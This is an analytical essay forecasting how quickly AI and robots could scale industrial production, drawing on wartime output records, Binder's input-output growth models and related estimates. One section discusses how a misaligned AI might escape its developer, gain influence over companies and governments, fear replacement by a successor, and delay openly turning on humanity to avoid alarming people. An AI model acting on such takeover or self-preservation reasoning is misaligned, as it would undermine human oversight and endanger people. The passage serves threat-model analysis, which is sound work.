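Even without a government's help, an AI could have plenty of money. Alexander points out that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, so an AI company could buy factories. It could also attract workers from other jobs with higher pay.

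But buying a car company does not give the buyer control over its suppliers. A reader of *How quickly could robots scale up* objected that the bottleneck is usually the supply and flow of materials, and rarely the factory. A wartime government could order a mill to serve bomber plants first, but a firm has to outbid the mill's other customers. A firm also can't ration electricity or overrule a town that refuses a permit.

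Production surges since 2007 are therefore a better starting point for this case than World War II. American and European shell production together multiplied by about 1.7 a year. At three times that pace, it would multiply by 4.9 a year, slightly faster than American tank production grew from 1940 to 1943. Production of simple goods made from parts that are already plentiful could grow faster, as Ukraine's drone production did.

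### An AI acting against human wishes

An AI that escaped from its developer would be in a much weaker position. Lifland told AXRP that it would have little computing power, because the leading companies control most of the advanced chips, and that the more it spread, the more likely people would be to notice it. It might fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, would usually do better to stay and gain influence over the company and then the government. He thinks escape is more attractive if the AI expects its developer to replace it with a successor with different goals.

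Factories are even harder to hide than computers, because they need land, power, deliveries and, at first, thousands of workers. Once people understood what the factories were for, workers could quit or damage machines, and a government could cut off the electricity.

Attacks do not always stop production from growing. German arms output, for example, rose until mid-1944 despite heavy bombing. If an industry would otherwise grow at the rate of American fighter production, opponents would have to destroy 64 per cent of its capacity each year to keep output constant. But Germany had a state, an army and control over its workers. A new robot industry might depend on a single plant for a crucial part, and losing that plant could halt all production. Until an AI had enough robots to run and defend its own supply chain, open resistance could easily delay it by more time than better planning saved.

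A hostile AI might also choose to go slowly. In *AI 2027*, the AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027 but does not turn on humanity until 2030. Lifland explains that it loses very little by waiting and wants to be sure it can survive without people. Such an AI would give up some speed to avoid alarming anyone. A forecaster estimating how soon it could have its own industry should start from the pace an AI could reach by working through governments or firms, then add time for caution.

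## Correcting for idle resources and for robots that build robots

A forecast based on the wartime record needs two further corrections, one downward and one upward. The United States began mobilizing with millions of people out of work and most of its supply chain at home, and a programme without those advantages would probably grow more slowly. But wartime factories could not manufacture their own workers. Once robots can make more robots, output could keep growing long after a wartime surge would have levelled off.

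### Idle workers and machines in 1940

American unemployment averaged 14.6 per cent in 1940, or about 8 million people, on the usual historical estimate. Counting people on government work-relief schemes as employed brings the rate closer to 9.5 per cent. By 1944 unemployment was 1.2 per cent. With a labour force of constant size, a fall from 14.6 to 1.2 per cent raises employment by 16 per cent. In 2025 the American rate was a little over 4 per cent, so a fall to the 1944 level would have raised employment by only about 3 per cent.

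AI could bring the slack back. If it put another tenth of American workers out of work, unemployment would return to about its 1940 level. Those people would need training for factory work, but wartime aircraft plants trained newcomers quickly.

A shortage of idle workers also matters less for one product than for industry as a whole. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year might take 800,000 factory workers on the highest estimate, about half a per cent of the American labour force. The aircraft industry employed almost 4 per cent of civilian workers in late 1943. So a forecast for robots alone needs only a small correction for labour, much smaller than a forecast for all of manufacturing needs.

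Machines sit idle more than workers do. Many American factories ran a single shift before the war, and many plants still stand idle at night and on weekends. In 1940, unemployed people could staff the extra shifts, but today a firm would have to hire workers away from other employers or wait for robots.

### Which country resembles the America of 1940

These are rounded figures for the mid-2020s, next to those for the United States in 1940.

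| | United States, 1940 | United States now | China now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 14.6 per cent | Just over 4 per cent | About 5 per cent in cities |
| Share of the world's steel output | About 40 per cent | About 4 per cent | About half |
| Share of the world's machine-tool output | One of the two largest makers | Under a tenth | About a third |
| Manufacturing workers | 10 to 11 million | About 13 million | More than 100 million |

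Machine tools may be the most important row, because waiting for them delayed so many wartime plants. American toolmakers raised yearly shipments from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942. A country that imports many of its tools would have to persuade foreign suppliers to expand, and those suppliers might serve their own governments first.

China also has the parts makers. Denain and Rivière observe that in China, robot gear makers, robot assemblers and their customers are in the same industrial districts, so they can improve designs much faster than Japanese gear makers with distant customers. China's industry is therefore a fairer modern counterpart to American industry in 1940 than today's American industry is. For a programme confined to the United States, the American surges since 2007 are a better starting point.

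China would face two constraints that wartime America did not: a shrinking working-age population and an inability to make the most advanced chips in quantity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about nine-tenths of those chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print their finest patterns. ASML sold only 44 of these machines in 2024, and export controls keep them out of China. In 1940, America depended on imports for some materials, above all rubber, but it could make nearly all the machinery it needed, whereas neither America nor China can now make nearly all the machinery needed for advanced chips.

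### Why mobilization levels off

American munitions output stopped growing partly because the armed forces needed fewer weapons and partly because the country was running short of workers. The labour force grew from about 56 million in 1940 to 66 million in 1944, including the armed forces, which took more than 11 million people. Civilian employment rose by only about 14 per cent.

Extra machines are of limited use without people to run them. With the weights that Field uses for American manufacturing, doubling the machinery alone raises output by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23 per cent, while doubling the workforce as well doubles output. Factories can make robots, which can then run other machines. Binder points out that Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because more factories would have nobody to staff them. Robots could staff those factories, which would make it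 worthwhile to reinvest far more.

This correction hardly changes a three-year forecast. Denain and Rivière leave it out because robots could add much to the workforce only after factories had made many of them. But it could matter soon afterwards. A robot working all 8,760 hours of the year would work as many hours as 4.4 people working 2,000 hours each. If each robot matched a person's hourly output, 3 million of them would do the work of 13 million people, about as many as American manufacturing employs.

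### Binder's model, step by step

Binder explains his method in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a series. To the government's tables of purchases between industries, he adds figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. The goods an economy produces must then cover four uses:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the goods that industries use up, such as the steel in a machine, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. B(dx/dt) is the new equipment and buildings that industries need in order to grow, and c is household consumption. Binder sets c to zero, so that the economy reinvests everything, and lets all industries grow at the same rate, g. That gives

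x − Ax − Dx = gBx

The fastest growth rate the economy can sustain is the largest g that solves this equation without negative output in any industry. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

With only one industry, the formula becomes g = (1 − a − d)/b. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 45 cents of materials (a), wears out 5 cents of equipment (d) and requires 80 cents' worth of installed equipment (b). Then g is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625 a year, and output doubles in ln 2/0.625 = 1.1 years. These numbers are illustrative, but Binder's full calculation, with 398 industries and free labour, also gives 1.1 years.

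He then adds costs one at a time. The table shows his growth rates as doubling times in months. "Round the clock" means staffing every plant day and night, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance. "No stops" is a theoretical limit.

| Costs included | Present hours | Round the clock | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
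| Plus construction lags | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus household consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots add little to the doubling time because they are cheap compared with the labour they replace. Binder assumes a mass-produced body costing $30,000. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would produce about $260,000 worth in a year and pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, an economy working present hours would take 25 months to double instead of 15.

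For construction, he assumes average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average lag is about half the building time, because builders keep adding materials until just before completion. These lags are much shorter than those in wartime. With lags of a year for buildings and six months for equipment, roughly what the wartime aircraft plants imply, growth would be slower but would still continue, with a round-the-clock doubling time of about 15 months before accounting for the extra mining and energy.

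The assumption about consumption makes the largest difference and is the least certain. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much people would save, which implies that the economy would reinvest a little over half of what it could. That share might be higher if governments are competing with each other, or lower if voters in a rich democracy insist on consuming more.

In the central case, output doubles every 14 months, which means it grows 1.8-fold each year. That is slower than American fighter production, which grew 2.8-fold a year, but much faster than American industrial output as a whole, which grew 1.25-fold. The larger difference is in how long the growth lasts. Four years of growth at the fighter rate, followed by a halt, multiplies output by 61. At 1.8-fold a year, output passes that level after seven years and continues to grow.

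All these figures assume present-day production methods. Binder has since estimated that existing or older methods, chosen to suit cheap robot labour, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some of the gain comes from mid-century methods. The maximum growth rate he calculates from American tables has more than halved since 1947, because factories came to use more machinery and fewer people. If robots made labour cheap again, a factory more like those of the 1940s could be a better investment. The four-to-eight-month estimate is less reliable, since it combines several uncertain gains.

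### The first few years are slower

The American economy could not immediately grow at the maximum rate, because it makes too few of the goods that expand production. Machinery is about 1 per cent of output today and would be 17 per cent in an economy growing at that rate. Construction would rise from 5 to almost 20 per cent.

Binder therefore built a second model, with 71 industries, in which a planner moves the economy towards the faster mix without letting consumption fall below its present level. He treats electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy. He counts time from the point when AI and robots can do all the work.

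| Assumptions | Years until energy output doubles | Until it quadruples | Until it is 8 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present hours, no construction lag | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Round the clock, no construction lag | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Round the clock, half-year lag, half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 | – |

He bases his summary, that electricity would double in about four years and again in about two more, on the last row. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity takes longer to double because power stations need a lot of equipment and the industry is already large. With a one-year lag and only 30 per cent of output saved, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

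A simpler version of the calculation shows how much the initial investment matters. Suppose that investors put a share s of national output into a robot-run sector that reinvests everything and grows at rate g. If an economy needs κ dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, total output doubles after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

With g at 0.6 and κ at 3, investing 13 per cent of output, roughly what Americans now put into physical capital, doubles the economy in 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1 per cent doubles it in 12.5 years. A wartime government had to keep diverting resources to expand its arms industry, whereas a sector of robots that build robots would soon supply most of its own investment. A country could therefore start an industrial explosion without wartime levels of sacrifice, though it would take longer.

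### Why converting old factories saves so little time

In one version of the transition model, the planner can also take apart existing buildings and machines and reuse them elsewhere. Even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of their value, energy output doubles at most a few months sooner. This seems to contradict the usual picture of the war, in which car plants switched to making tanks and bombers and output rose sharply.

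Much of the difference arises because wartime governments wanted more of a few products, so they could take tools and workers from the rest of the economy. Binder asks how fast the whole economy can grow, and moving a machine from one industry to another does not increase the total number of machines. The buildings that a fast-growing economy would not need are also mostly houses, shops and offices, which are of little use for making steel or electricity.

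The model also protects household consumption, whereas wartime governments restricted it. The United States banned new cars, and the Soviet Union cut household consumption per worker by two-fifths. Binder finds that putting off purchases of durable goods would free very little, because they make up less than 2 per cent of consumption in his data. That figure looks low, since the American national accounts put durables at about a tenth of consumer spending, although part of that pays for imports and shops' margins, and cutting that part would not free any American machinery. A government willing to impose shortages could probably save more time than the model allows.

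Most of the wartime growth in aircraft production depended on new plants, so the usual picture of the war is also partly wrong. In the model, however, existing factories do provide a large gain if they run longer hours. With no construction lag, running them around the clock brings the first doubling forward by almost two years. Converting car plants is still worth including in a forecast of how many robots the world could make in three years, but it makes little difference to a forecast of how large the economy could become in ten years.

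### Two other estimates of about a year

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a similar doubling time. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to reproduce their own value. Running day and night would shorten this, and Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut the time by a further factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

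Their other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They raise this figure to one or two years because the price of a robot covers only the rent of a factory, while rapid growth requires building new ones. They then lower it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. They trust this method less, and their appendix gives a more cautious final estimate, a doubling time "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

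In *AI 2027*, the robot economy would double in about a year if it were entirely self-sufficient, but it doubles faster because it can trade with the human economy. The scenario's co-authors point out that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory does not produce steel mills or machine tools, so the weight of its output is weak evidence of how soon it could reproduce itself.

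Agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their preferred method, and *AI 2027* refers readers to an earlier report from Forethought, which also published Davidson and Hadshar's paper. Binder's estimate is the most detailed and the only one that tracks what each industry needs from the others.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the number of robots took a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, there would be 256 times as many robots after five years, compared with 32 times as many at a constant growth rate.

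The wartime evidence suggests much less acceleration from practice alone. If total cost falls by 4 to 7 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, halving the cost takes 10 to 17 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar rely on data from industries that also benefited from decades of research. A superhuman AI might do that research in a few years, but the acceleration would then depend on how fast it could invent, which we cannot infer from the production record.

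### Work that machines cannot do

If robots could do 95 per cent of the work, people would still have to do the rest. Binder argues that the workers whom machines replaced could move to those remaining tasks, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. This is persuasive for tasks that most people can learn. It is less so for scarce skills, since the wartime aircraft companies could hire plenty of workers but not enough managers.

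Experts disagree widely about how soon machines could do nearly all the work. In Asterisk's discussion, the researcher Ajeya Cotra thought that AI able to sustain itself without humans would more likely than not arrive within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, because his reporting on driverless cars and delivery robots had taught him that practical obstacles take longer to overcome than people expect. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth of more than 30 per cent a year by the end of this century. That estimate is dated, because AI has advanced a great deal since then.

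Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but thinks it provides very little evidence about how likely one is. That seems right, because the model's estimate of speed assumes that AI and robots can do the work and that people let them.

### Chips, energy and raw materials

Chips look like a minor cost in Binder's model. He estimates that a server with eight advanced chips, including its share of a data centre, costs about $425,000 and could replace more than a hundred workers. But a cheap part can still hold up production, as shell bodies did in the United States after 2022. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, longer than the average wartime aircraft plant took to reach full operation. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck,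 though he has not studied the question in detail and acknowledges that his broad industry categories might hide one. Older kinds of chip would be easier to make in larger numbers. A doubling time of about a year is least certain for the computing that robots depend on, because no one has yet modelled the machines that make advanced chips separately.

Raw materials are a more familiar objection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. Binder's figures support this for oil. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels that remain. An economy five times as large would need more oil than could be extracted at any reasonable cost, so it would have to run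 mainly on something else.

Growth is slower without fossil fuels. With round-the-clock work and no construction lags, the economy doubles in 11 months on fossil fuels, 17 months on nuclear power and 18 months on solar power with four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage is too little to keep factories running through a long winter night, so the doubling time on solar power is probably longer.

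Metals are less of a problem. Iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper is scarcer, and if the economy were ten times its current size, miners would be working ore so poor that each tonne of copper needed about three times as much equipment. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring if the cables are thicker. Mining is such a small part of the economy that even large increases in the cost of metals barely change the growth rate. Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth. But an economy that doubled every year would have months to find substitutes, rather than the decades that past economies had.

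An industrial explosion on Earth would eventually level off too. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman puts human energy use at around 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching Earth at about 2 × 10^17. Using 5 per cent of that sunlight would provide about a thousand times as much energy as people use now. Reaching that level would take about ten doublings, or roughly a decade at one doubling a year.

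### Whether governments would allow it

Rules on land, building and power stations could delay growth more than any shortage. Shulman replies that some places would waive them. If the United States refused to let robots build freely and the United Arab Emirates allowed it, the Emirates could become many times richer and perhaps militarily dominant, and countries that refused would come under pressure to follow. Binder makes the same argument about American states and about China.

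This reply is stronger for factories than for the whole supply chain. A small, permissive state can offer land and permits, but at first it would have to import chips and machine tools, and a few countries control the supply of those. If those countries agreed to withhold them, the state might take many years to build its own. Competition makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a delay long enough to matter for a five-year forecast.

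### Machines that grow like living things

Some forecasters think a year is far too long, because living things reproduce much faster. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that fruit flies in ideal conditions can double in number in days, and rats in about six weeks. They treat days or weeks as a limit on how fast robots could eventually double. *AI 2027* goes further and describes something like an artificial alga that could double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. Such growth would make the wartime comparison irrelevant, since it would need no assembly plants, machine tools or factory workers.

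Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and that an economy is more complex than any organism. Shulman agreed about the trend but thought scarce food explained much of it. Wild animals spend most of their energy finding something to eat, whereas farm chickens with unlimited feed take only six weeks to grow larger than wild adults. People also need years to learn what they need to know, while a trained AI can be copied at once.

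His answer weakens the objection without removing it. A chicken turns prepared feed into more chicken, but an industrial economy has to turn ore into thousands of different products. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that nobody can give a fruit fly arbitrary instructions. Biology shows that matter can copy itself in days, but not that anything which copies itself that quickly could also build a power station.

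Someone would also have to invent these machines, using existing laboratories and equipment. We can learn little from the wartime record about how long that would take, because even synthetic rubber relied on chemistry that companies already knew. A forecaster who thinks such an invention is possible within the period should forecast that case separately, because an average of a one-year doubling time and a one-week doubling time would describe neither kind of economy.
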